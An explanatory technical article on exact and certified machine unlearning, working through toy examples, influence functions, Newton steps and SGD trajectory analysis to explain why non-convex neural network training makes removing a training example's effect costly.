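# Exact unlearning in neural networks: why non-convex training makes it costly and data influence hard to trace

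## What would it mean to remove a training example exactly?

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to remove the effect of chosen training examples from a trained model. The examples to be removed form the *forget set*, and the rest form the *retain set*. One method that always works is *retraining from scratch*, which means discarding the model and repeating the whole training procedure on the retain set only. For a large neural network, this can take about as much computation as the original training. Exact unlearning aims for the same result as retraining, and most research on it focuses on achieving that result with less computation.

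Researchers already receive requests to remove data. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email that one of its authors received from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, and *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points to similar provisions in California and Canada. Deleting a stored record does not change a model already trained on it, and it is less settled whether such laws cover the model as well as the database. Ginart and colleagues cite legal scholars who think that continued use of the model could be unlawful on some readings. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić,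 Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) adds that data may also need to be removed because it is copyrighted, was collected unlawfully, or is poisoned, meaning that it corrupts the model's behaviour.

### How a network learns from its examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result. In a *dense* network, every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. A *convolutional* network slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position. A *graph* neural network handles linked items, such as papers that cite one another, and computes its description of each item partly from the item's neighbours.

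Training is a search for weights that make a *loss* small. Write $\ell(w; z)$ for the error that a model with weights $w$ makes on example $z$. The training loss is the average over a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples:

$$L(w; D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w; z_i).$$

The usual search method for networks is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). The weights start at random values. At each step the algorithm draws a small batch of $b$ examples, computes the gradient of their average loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

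$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \ell(w_t; z_i),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. One pass through the whole dataset is an *epoch*, and training normally takes many.

The result of this procedure depends on the random starting weights and batch order, and on parallel hardware it also depends on the timing of the computation. The algorithm evaluates each gradient at $w_t$, which depends on every earlier step, so an example in an early batch alters all the later steps, including those whose batches don't contain it. Subtracting the example's own gradients at the end does not undo its effect on the other gradients.

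How much the route taken in training matters depends on the shape of the loss. A *convex* loss is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of such a loss is also global, and if the loss is *strongly* convex, it has exactly one minimum, which training will approach from any start. Linear regression and logistic regression have convex losses. Stacked layers and non-linear units give neural networks a *non-convex* loss, which may have several separate minima, saddle points and regions that curve downwards.

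### Equality between two distributions

Bourtoule and colleagues define exact unlearning by comparing two procedures. One trains on the full dataset and then unlearns the forget set. The other trains on the retain set and never meets the forget set at all. Because training is random, each procedure yields a probability distribution over models, and unlearning is exact when the two distributions are identical. With $A$ for the training algorithm, $U$ for the unlearning algorithm, $D$ for the full dataset and $S$ for the forget set, the condition is

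$$U(A(D), S, D) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D \setminus S),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". Ginart and colleagues had stated much the same condition earlier, for one example at a time. They remarked that the goal is fairly obvious when training is deterministic, but that nobody had yet defined deletion for algorithms that involve chance.

A toy network shows why the definition compares distributions rather than two sets of weights. The network has a single weight $w$, which it applies twice, so its output is always $w^2$. It is trained with squared error on two examples whose correct outputs are 1 and 4. The average loss is lowest when $w^2$ equals the mean of the targets, 2.5, so it has two minima, at about $w = 1.58$ and $w = -1.58$, separated by a local maximum at zero. The starting weight is positive or negative with equal probability, and gradient descent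 on the average loss takes steps small enough that the weight never changes sign.

Suppose someone asks to remove the example with target 4. The minima for the remaining example are at $1$ and $-1$, and retraining from scratch reaches each half the time. The original run ended at $1.58$, and an unlearning procedure moves the weight to $1$. An auditor checks this by retraining once, starts on the negative side, and gets $-1$. The two weights differ by 2, although the removal was perfect. If the auditor's run had reached $1$ instead, the original weight would have differed from it by only 0.58, and so would have looked better than the perfect removal did, even though nothing had been removed. Two runs retrained from scratch would also fail this comparison half the time, because they would reach different minima.

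Comparing distributions instead avoids this problem. Training and then shifting the weight to the nearer minimum gives $1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time, exactly as retraining does. A procedure that always returned $1$ would fail, even though retraining can also return $1$. This test is strict, since $1$ and $-1$ give the same predictions. Real networks have the same redundancy on a much larger scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that reordering a network's units can move its weights a long way without changing the function it computes.

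Comparing weights cannot prove whether an example was removed, even if the weights are equal. If the toy dataset had contained a third example with target 2.5, the mean would have been the same with or without it, and so would the trained weight. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, conclude from such coincidences that unlearning is a property of the algorithm and that nobody can determine from the finished weights whether it happened. The one exception is when the starting weights, the batch order and every other source of chance are fixed in advance. Retraining then has a single possible outcome, and matching those weights becomes the right test.

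The definition is also narrower than the everyday meaning of "forget". A model that has exactly unlearned a photograph of a cat may still recognise the cat, because it was trained on pictures of other cats. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose calling the removal of particular examples "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Exact unlearning, in the older sense used here, is untraining in their terms.

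### Approximate and certified unlearning

*Approximate unlearning* produces a model close to the retrained one, faster than retraining would, usually by adjusting the trained weights. Even a very close model can reveal that the removed example was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives a regression example in which the input of example $i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and its target is $i$. A linear model that starts from zero gives position $i$ a non-zero weight only if example $i$ was in the training data. A removal method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 brings the model very near to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that the example was there.

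Guo and colleagues therefore put the condition on probabilities, following differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any one record can affect a published result. For small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and for every set $R$ of possible models, both of these must hold:

$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R] + \delta.$$

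The two inequalities require that any property of the model an observer might check be almost equally likely after unlearning and after retraining. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio of the two probabilities. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 1.105 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The number $\delta$ allows for cases in which that limit fails. Both inequalities are necessary. The toy procedure that always returns $1$ satisfies the upper one once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.69. But it never returns $-1$, which retraining returns half the time, so it violates the lower one for every $\varepsilon$ unless $\delta$ is at least one half.

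*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) notes that setting both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero gives back exact unlearning. The paper also restates the condition as a guessing game, in which an observer receives a model and must decide whether it came from unlearning or retraining. At $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, the observer's two error rates add up to at least 1, so the observer can do no better than chance. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an observer who errs equally often in both directions is still wrong at least 47.5% of the time.

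*Certified unlearning* is approximate unlearning with a proof that the inequalities hold for stated values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests, which can make a method look better than it is. Hayes and colleagues attacked supposedly unlearned image classifiers and language models using a separate decision rule for each example, and found that the weaker attacks in common use had overestimated how much privacy the unlearning methods gave.

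Unlearning certificates also differ in the reference they use for comparison. Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear models with convex losses, using retraining as the reference. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) offers a guarantee that does not assume convexity, but its definition only requires that some "certifying algorithm" exist to serve as the reference. That algorithm need not be ordinary retraining, so a small $\varepsilon$ is informative only if the reader knows what the reference is.

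### The standard argument from non-convexity

In the survey *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the usual explanation for why exact unlearning is harder for neural networks. They write that early exact methods dealt with models that have convex losses, where the influence of the data is easier to trace. Complex models such as neural networks have non-convex losses. Optimising these takes more resources than convex optimisation and can lead to several different local optima, which makes the data hard to track. Fast exact unlearning is therefore challenging.

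The conclusion is widely shared, but Li and colleagues do not derive the steps that lead to it, and the inference from many optima to untraceable data is doubtful as it stands. The toy network has two minima, yet tracing is trivial. Given the trained weight, the number of examples $n$ and the deleted example's target $t$, the new value of $w^2$ is $(nw^2 - t)/(n-1)$, and $w$ keeps its old sign. For the case above this gives $(2 \times 2.5 - 4)/1 = 1$, which is correct. A real network has no comparable formula for where its minima lie, and there is no assurance that training reaches one or that it would have settled in the same basin without the deleted example. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) supports this point theoretically. Its proofs assume convexity so that the minimum is unique, but it states that they should extend to some non-convex losses, provided that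 the minimum after deletion stays in the original basin and the loss is strongly convex there.

Bourtoule and colleagues give four reasons why unlearning is hard: poor understanding of how each data point affects a model, randomness in training, updates that build on earlier updates, and the many solutions a learning algorithm may reach. Only the last is about multiple minima. Randomness and cumulative updates are also present when SGD runs on a convex loss, but they cause less difficulty there because, if the loss is strongly convex and training continues to the minimum, the final model doesn't depend on the steps taken to reach it.

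### Three meanings of "intractable"

Writers often call exact unlearning of deep networks intractable, and the word can stand for three quite different claims.

Saying that a training example cannot be removed exactly without retraining may mean that nobody has a *closed formula* that takes the trained weights and the forget set and returns what retraining would have given. Bourtoule and colleagues make this claim, saying that no efficient function measures one point's influence on the weights, so a developer cannot return to an earlier state of the model without a saved copy. Hayes and colleagues describe tracing, and even defining, an individual's influence as an open research problem. This limit reflects present knowledge, and a discovery could change it.

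"Intractable" may also mean *too expensive in practice*. Any learning algorithm can be rerun without the deleted data, so Ginart and colleagues treat the difficulty of deletion as entirely computational. Bourtoule and colleagues use "intractable" to describe the time and computing power that repeated retraining on large datasets would take. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than 100 million dollars. Splitting the data among separate sub-models lets a developer retrain only some of them, but this saves nothing if the forget set includes data from every sub-model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, judge exact unlearning rarely attainable for large-scale models. The、expense depends on scale, however. A small network that trains in five minutes also has a non-convex loss, and its owner can remove any example exactly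 by retraining it.

The third claim, *provably hard*, requires a theorem showing that no procedure of a specified kind can succeed. Radić and colleagues prove such theorems for unlearners that receive only the trained model and the forget set. These inputs don't always determine the correct result, because two datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. Their examples include the hard-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training problem is convex.

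## Why is removal cheap when the loss is convex?

For some models, removing an example takes two subtractions. Suppose a model predicts $y = \theta x$ and learns its single weight $\theta$ by least squares from three examples, $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$. The squared error is smallest at

$$\theta = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1+4+18}{1+4+9} = \frac{23}{14} \approx 1.64.$$

To delete $(3,6)$, the developer subtracts 18 from the stored numerator and 9 from the stored denominator. That leaves $5/5 = 1$, exactly what retraining on the other two examples gives. With a million examples, the deletion would still take two subtractions and a division.

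The developer needs the two sums because the trained weight alone doesn't determine the weight after a deletion. If the dataset had contained every example twice, the sums would have been 46 and 28, and the trained weight would still have been $23/14$. Deleting one copy of $(3,6)$ would then give $28/19$, or about 1.47, instead of 1. The same problem arises for the support vector machine in Radić and colleagues' counterexample.

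### Models that see the data only through sums

Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, turned this trick into a general method. It applies to any learning algorithm that uses a fixed number of sums over the training data and never looks at single examples:

$$w = \text{Learn}\Big(\sum_i g_1(z_i),\ \dots,\ \sum_i g_m(z_i)\Big).$$

To delete an example $z_p$, the developer subtracts $g_k(z_p)$ from each sum and reruns the last step. Retraining without $z_p$ would produce the same sums, so the two models are identical. Linear regression has this form, as does naive Bayes, a classifier that works from counts of how often each feature occurs with each label. Cao and Yang tried the method on a version of Zozzle, a naive Bayes detector of malicious JavaScript, and removal took just under a second, compared with 26 hours for retraining.

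In linear regression with $d$ weights, the sums are the matrix $A = \sum x_i x_i^\top$ and the vector $c = \sum y_i x_i$, and the trained weights are $w = A^{-1}c$. Deleting one example $(x, y)$ subtracts $xx^\top$ from $A$, a change of rank one. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for such changes, gives the new inverse from the old one in about $d^2$ operations, where a fresh inversion takes about $d^3$. The new weights are

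$$w_{-} = w - \frac{A^{-1}x\,(y - x^\top w)}{1-h}, \qquad h = x^\top A^{-1} x.$$

The number $h$ is the example's *leverage*, which measures how strongly the example pulls the fitted line towards itself. In the small dataset, $(3,6)$ has leverage $9/14$ and the model misses its target by $15/14$. Putting these values into the formula gives 1 again.

Convexity has little to do with why some models are easy to correct. Naive Bayes is fast to correct because training it only involves counting. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its examples and compares new inputs with them. It doesn't minimise a loss at all, and Guo and colleagues point out that deleting an example from it is trivial.

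Gradient descent is harder to fit into the scheme, because the quantities it sums depend on the current weights, and so on every earlier step. Cao and Yang's answer is to start from the trained weights, drop the example and carry on training until the algorithm converges again. A detector of malicious PDF files needed 2.4 iterations on average this way, against 42 for retraining. (The dataset had only 65 files, so starting the program took most of the time and the saving in seconds was negligible.)

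If the algorithm can converge to only one state, resuming and retraining reach the same state. Where several end states exist, Cao and Yang count a removal as complete when it matches one of the models that retraining could have produced. This is weaker than requiring equal distributions, since the procedure that always returned the positive weight in the earlier two-minimum network would pass. The saving in computation is also uncertain for networks. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2023) judge in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* that the summation form has little advantage over retraining when the algorithm is SGD.

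### One step towards the new minimum

For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a label, no fixed set of sums determines the minimum. The developer can instead use the fact that the gradient is zero at the minimum.

Let $\hat w$ be the minimum of the average loss $L(w; D)$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and let $\hat w_\epsilon$ be the minimum of $L(w; D) + \epsilon\,\ell(w; z)$. At this new minimum,

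$$\nabla L(\hat w_\epsilon; D) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(\hat w_\epsilon; z) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat w_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(\hat w; z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat w_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\hat w; z).$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\hat w$, which describes the curvature of the loss. The derivative on the right is the *influence function* of $z$. It comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) popularized it in machine learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of how much the other examples resist the removal of $z$. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, this resistance is small and the weights move far.

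Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$:

$$\hat w_{-z} \approx \hat w + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\hat w; z).$$

This estimate is poor on the three-example regression. It moves the weight from 1.64 to 1.41, when the right answer is 1. This happens because the Hessian still includes the deleted example's curvature, which is most of the total when there are only three examples.

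A *Newton step* corrects this by using the curvature of the retain set alone. Let $F_-$ be the sum of the losses on the retained examples. The gradients of all the examples add up to zero at $\hat w$, so the gradient of $F_-$ there must be $-\nabla\ell(\hat w; z)$. The developer can therefore find it from the deleted example, without going through the others. Newton's method replaces $F_-$ with the quadratic that has the same gradient and curvature at $\hat w$, and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic:

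$$w^{-} = \hat w + H_{-}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\hat w; z), \qquad H_- = \nabla^2 F_-(\hat w).$$

In the regression example, $H_-$ is 10 and the gradient is $-45/7$, so the weight falls by $9/14$ to exactly 1. One step is enough because squared error is quadratic in the weights. The logistic loss isn't quadratic, so one step gets close to the new minimum but doesn't reach it.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived how closely the two methods approximate retraining. They studied logistic regression on $n$ examples with $d$ Gaussian features, where $d$ is far below $\sqrt{n}$. For one randomly chosen deletion, the Newton step's result differs from the retrained weights by order $d/n^2$, and the influence function's by order $d^{3/2}/n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The Newton step is closer by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$,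 or roughly ten for a model with 100 weights. Gaussian features are a deliberately simple case, but the Newton step was also clearly more accurate when they removed film reviews from a sentiment classifier. The influence function remains popular because it can reuse one inverted Hessian for every deletion, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each forget set.

With convexity alone, then, only *approximate* removal takes little computation. To remove the example exactly from a logistic regression, a developer would have to keep taking steps until the error vanished, which amounts to retraining from a good starting position because each step needs the gradients of all the retained examples.

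### Hiding the error that remains

After one Newton step, the gradient on the retain set is small but usually not zero. Guo and colleagues call this the *gradient residual*. Its direction can reveal something about the deleted example, so a small residual isn't enough for certified removal.

To mask the error left by a later Newton step, the developer draws a random vector $b$ before training and adds the term $b^\top w$ to the loss, which tilts it slightly in a random direction. Suppose the Newton step leaves a gradient residual $u$ on the tilted loss. The resulting weights are then the exact minimum for tilt $b - u$ instead of $b$. Someone who sees only the weights can't tell whether they came from unlearning with tilt $b$ or from retraining with tilt $b - u$. If the spread of $b$ is much larger than $u$, the two tilts are almost equally likely, and the inequalities for certified unlearning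 follow.

The amount of noise needed depends on the guarantee. With Gaussian noise, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$ requires a standard deviation about 4.4 times the largest possible residual. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, Guo and colleagues prove that the residual is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. In their experiments, a second bound computed from the actual data was several orders of magnitude smaller, and the true residual was smaller still.

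Residuals from successive deletions add up, and the noise can mask only a limited total. When the accumulated bound exceeds that limit, the developer has to retrain from scratch with fresh noise. Until then, removal is much faster than retraining. On a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, one removal took 0.04 seconds and training took 15.6. Removing oddly shaped digits added more to the accumulated bound than removing typical ones, because the model had depended more on the odd ones.

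Adding more noise allows more deletions before retraining but lowers accuracy. Guo and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognise scenes, using image features from a network trained on public pictures. A classifier that could handle over 10,000 removals before retraining was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. This considerable drop in accuracy occurs even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. The certificate also compares the unlearned model with one retrained on the *noisy* loss, so it does not guarantee the model that ordinary training would have produced.

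In theory, least squares needs no noise if training reached the minimum, because the removal is then exact and the residual is zero. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reports that on NYU-Depth, a dataset of indoor scenes, the residual after Guo and colleagues' update stayed above zero even after long training, so the method still needed noise.

The quadratic approximation is also less reliable when the forget set is unlike the rest of the data, for example when most deletion requests come from one country. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that the error bound then grows, so the developer has to add more noise to cover it. Their measurements come from a small convolutional network, but the argument does not depend on that kind of model. They propose taking several shorter Newton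 steps, each within a region where the quadratic still fits well.

### How accurate can the result be?

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, asked how much accuracy any unlearning method must give up, regardless of its running time. They measure the *excess risk*, which is the expected loss on new data above the lowest achievable. After the deletion of up to $m$ out of $n$ examples, the best possible excess risk is of order

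$$\frac{1}{n} + \Big(\frac{m}{n}\Big)^2 e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)},$$

up to a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves. The term $1/n$ is the ordinary cost of learning from a finite sample. The rest is the penalty for unlearning, and for retraining from scratch it is $(m/n)^2$. The exponential factor hardly differs from 1 unless $\varepsilon$ is comparable to the number of weights $d$, which would make the guarantee very weak. For any useful guarantee, therefore, retraining is about as accurate as unlearning can be.

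The Newton method adds a term of order $d^2m^4/(\varepsilon^2 n^4)$ to the retraining rate. With $n = 100{,}000$ examples, $d = 100$ weights and $\varepsilon = 1$, and ignoring constants, this term is about $10^{-12}$ for $m = 10$ deletions, far below the sampling error of $10^{-5}$. For 1,000 deletions it reaches $10^{-4}$, as large as the penalty for retraining. The method therefore loses almost no accuracy for small requests, but the loss starts to matter when about 1% of the examples are deleted.

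These results do not establish how much computation removal needs. Regehr and colleagues' own algorithm retrains on the retain set as one of its steps, and they leave open what is achievable with limited storage or time. One earlier method they list resumes training from the old weights, but they report only a logarithmic speedup over retraining. In theory, at least, not every removal method needs far less computation than retraining, even when the loss is strongly convex.

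### What strong convexity contributes

A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount $\mu > 0$ in every direction. It therefore has a single minimum, which training can reach by any route, and its Hessian has an inverse, which both the influence function and the Newton step need. Deleting a few examples also can't move the minimum far. If no example's gradient is longer than $G$, Regehr and colleagues' analysis implies that deleting $m$ of the $n$ examples shifts the minimum by at most $2Gm/(\mu(n-m))$. When $G/\mu$ is 10, deleting one example out of 10,000 moves the weights by no more than about 0.002.

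Convexity alone does not guarantee a unique minimum. Suppose the regression model had two weights and predicted $y = (a+b)x$. The loss would still be convex, but every point on the line $a + b = 23/14$ would minimise it. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount at each step, so their difference stays constant and the trained weights depend on the initial ones. The Hessian also has no inverse.

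Ordinary logistic regression is convex, but its curvature fades exponentially as the weights grow, so no single $\mu$ works everywhere. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights, but Rubinstein and Hopkins note that this penalty is tiny in practice, which makes the older error bounds enormous. The standard assumptions also fail when a model has about as many weights as training examples. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* proves that one Newton step with Gaussian noise is still enough in that case, provided the number of deletions grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$.

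Recent proofs need strong convexity only locally. Rubinstein and Hopkins assume that the retain-set loss is strongly convex around the point the Newton step reaches, and that its curvature changes slowly along the way. From these assumptions they prove that a local minimum lies close to that point. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly shows that the influence function requires only an invertible Hessian at the trained weights. Rubinstein and Hopkins use convexity everywhere in the last step of their argument, to guarantee that the nearby minimum is the global one, and so the one retraining would reach. Without it, retraining could end up at a different minimum.

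## What breaks when the loss is non-convex?

A model with a single weight is enough to show how the corrections that work for convex losses can fail. Let the loss on example $i$ be

$$\ell(\theta; a_i) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)^2}{4} - a_i\theta.$$

The first term has minima at 1 and −1, with a ridge between them at 0. The second term tilts this shape, lowering the right-hand side if $a_i$ is positive and the left-hand side if $a_i$ is negative. The average loss over a dataset has the same form, with the mean $a$ in place of $a_i$.

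Suppose there are ten examples, nine with $a_i = -0.05$ and one with $a_i = 0.95$, so that $a = 0.05$. Gradient descent starts at $\theta = 0$, where the loss slopes gently down to the right, and takes small steps until it ends near 1.024. Without the tenth example, $a$ is −0.05, so retraining from the same start goes left and ends near −1.024.

The influence function puts the new weight at 0.982, and a Newton step puts it at 0.978. Both are close to the nearest minimum, which is now at 0.974, but far from the retrained model. They use only the slope and curvature at the trained weight, which would have been the same if descent had started at 0.5. From that start, retraining would have ended at 0.974, and both estimates would have been nearly right. The trained weight and the data are therefore not enough to determine the retrained weight, which also depends on the starting point. *Theoretical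 and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* argues more generally that retraining need not reach the weights the influence function predicts, because the formula doesn't account for the path that training takes.

The deletion moved the ridge from about −0.05 to about 0.05, past the starting point at 0. If the tilt $a$ had changed only from 0.001 to −0.001, the nearest minimum would have moved by 0.001, but the retrained weight would still have moved by 2. With a strongly convex loss, such a small change in the data can't move the retrained weight that far.

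If the start is instead random, and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, training and retraining end on opposite sides only for the 5% of starts that lie between the two positions of the ridge. Training on all the data ends on the right in 52.5% of runs, and retraining does so in 47.5%. A correction that always moved the weight to the nearest minimum would still end on the right in 52.5% of runs, so it would not be exact. But it would satisfy the inequalities for certified unlearning with $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon$ just over 0.1, which is a fairly strong guarantee. In a real network, nobody can calculate such an $\varepsilon$, because nobody knows where the ridges lie or how many starts a deletion would send to the other side.

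### How one example's effect spreads

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, worked out what happens to one example's effect during training. They compare two runs with the same starting weights and the same batches, except that the second run skips example $z$. Let $w_t$ and $w'_t$ be the weights of the two runs, and let $\Delta_t = w'_t - w_t$. The runs agree until step $s$, when $z$ first appears in a batch of $b$ examples. The second run leaves out its contribution, so just afterwards

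$$\Delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla\ell(w_s; z).$$

From then on, both runs use the same batches but compute their gradients at different weights. Writing $L_t$ for the average loss on batch $t$ and subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t - \eta_t\big[\nabla L_t(w'_t) - \nabla L_t(w_t)\big] \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_t$ at $w_t$. The approximation is good while the two runs are close together. Applying it at every remaining step produces a product of matrices:

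$$\Delta_T \approx (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla\ell(w_s; z).$$

If training lasts several epochs, each later appearance of $z$ adds another such term. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) uses the same recursion to estimate the gap between an original model and a retrained one. The formula requires the curvature at every point along the path, so it can't be evaluated from the final weights alone. It also assumes plain SGD. AdamW, the usual optimizer for large models, keeps running averages of past gradients, and a deleted example also affects later steps through those averages. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a separate version of the formula for AdamW.

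Whether the product shrinks or grows depends on the curvature. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, one step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta\lambda$. Take a learning rate of 0.1:

- With $\lambda = 1$, the factor is 0.9, and after 100 steps only about 0.003% of the difference remains.
- With $\lambda = 0$, the difference stays as it was.
- With $\lambda = -1$, the factor is 1.1, and after 100 steps the difference is nearly 14,000 times as large.
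- With $\lambda = 25$, the factor is −1.5. Each step overshoots, and the difference grows while changing sign.

Growth by overshooting can happen on a convex loss as well, if the learning rate is too high. Growth through negative curvature can't. In the one-weight example the curvature is $3\theta^2 - 1$, which is negative between about −0.58 and 0.58. Both runs start at 0, and the early steps drive them apart. (In a real network, the directions of high and low curvature also change from step to step, so the factors don't separate this neatly.)

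For a convex quadratic loss, the sum leads back to the influence function. Suppose each step uses the whole dataset and the original run is already at the minimum $\hat w$. Leaving $z$ out then adds $\frac{\eta}{n}\nabla\ell(\hat w; z)$ to the difference at every step, and each later step shrinks what the earlier ones added:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta H)^k\,\frac{\eta}{n}\nabla\ell(\hat w; z) = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat w; z).$$

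The right-hand side is the influence function's correction for a deletion. The sum converges only if every factor $1-\eta\lambda$ lies strictly between −1 and 1, which fails when the loss has zero or negative curvature in any direction.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded how much a single gradient step can change the distance between two runs, however far apart they are. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance between the runs by at most $1+\eta\beta$. If the loss is also convex and $\eta \le 2/\beta$, the distance can't grow. If the loss is strongly convex with constant $\mu$ and $\eta \le 2/(\beta+\mu)$, the factor is at most $1-\eta\beta\mu/(\beta+\mu)$. With $\beta = 10$, $\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is at most 2 in the non-convex case and about 0.91 in the strongly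 convex case. Over twenty steps, the non-convex bound allows the distance to grow by a factor of about a million, while the strongly convex bound guarantees that it shrinks to 15% or less of its initial value.

The matrix product is an approximation, and its error guarantee is weaker without convexity. For strongly convex losses and small enough learning rates, Hara and colleagues bound the error no matter how long training lasts. For non-convex losses, with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, their bound grows exponentially in $\sqrt{T}$.

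### Does the effect grow in practice?

These are worst-case limits, and a real run may stay far below them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested this by making two copies of a network, altering one slightly, and training both on the same batches with all other randomness fixed. Their main model was ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network trained to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. At the start of training, a change of 0.01% relative to the scale of the initial weights was enough to send the copies to different basins, and so was altering a single weight. In one version of the test, the change was in the direction of an extra training step on a random batch, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for a small change in the data.

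The same alterations had far less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large alterations, about 10% of the initial scale, had a visible effect. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also found an early turning point after which small changes matter much less. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the instability at the start.

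The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as it would have with a constant growth factor. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) did find exponential growth in small networks over a range of learning rates. It reports positive Lyapunov exponents, meaning that tiny differences multiply at a steady average rate. The two findings are compatible because a Lyapunov exponent describes differences too small to affect the curvature, while Kwok and colleagues followed differences that had become large. The small networks used the full dataset at every step, so different batches did not cause the runs to diverge in either experiment.

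### Which difficulties need a non-convex loss?

Bourtoule and colleagues give four reasons why unlearning is difficult: the influence of each example is unknown, training involves randomness, updates are incremental, and training may reach many different solutions. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) adds model size to a similar list, because every computation on a large model takes a lot of compute.

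The problem can arise without randomness. The one-weight example has a fixed start and no random batches, and the local corrections still fail. A developer who records the seeds and the batch order has a single target to reproduce, but no general shortcut to it. Randomness can also cause problems when the loss is convex. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* that SGD may not converge even on a strongly convex loss unless the learning rate follows a suitable schedule. With a constant rate, the weights usually keep moving around the minimum, and their final position depends on the most recent batches.

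When the loss is strongly convex and the steps are small enough, every factor in the matrix product has norm below 1, so the order of the early batches stops mattering and incremental updates do no lasting harm. This is not guaranteed when the loss is non-convex.

Not knowing each example's influence is more a result of these difficulties than a separate cause. Once the random seeds are fixed, an example's effect on the final weights is fully determined. Developers can find it by retraining without the example, but they lack a method that takes less computation.

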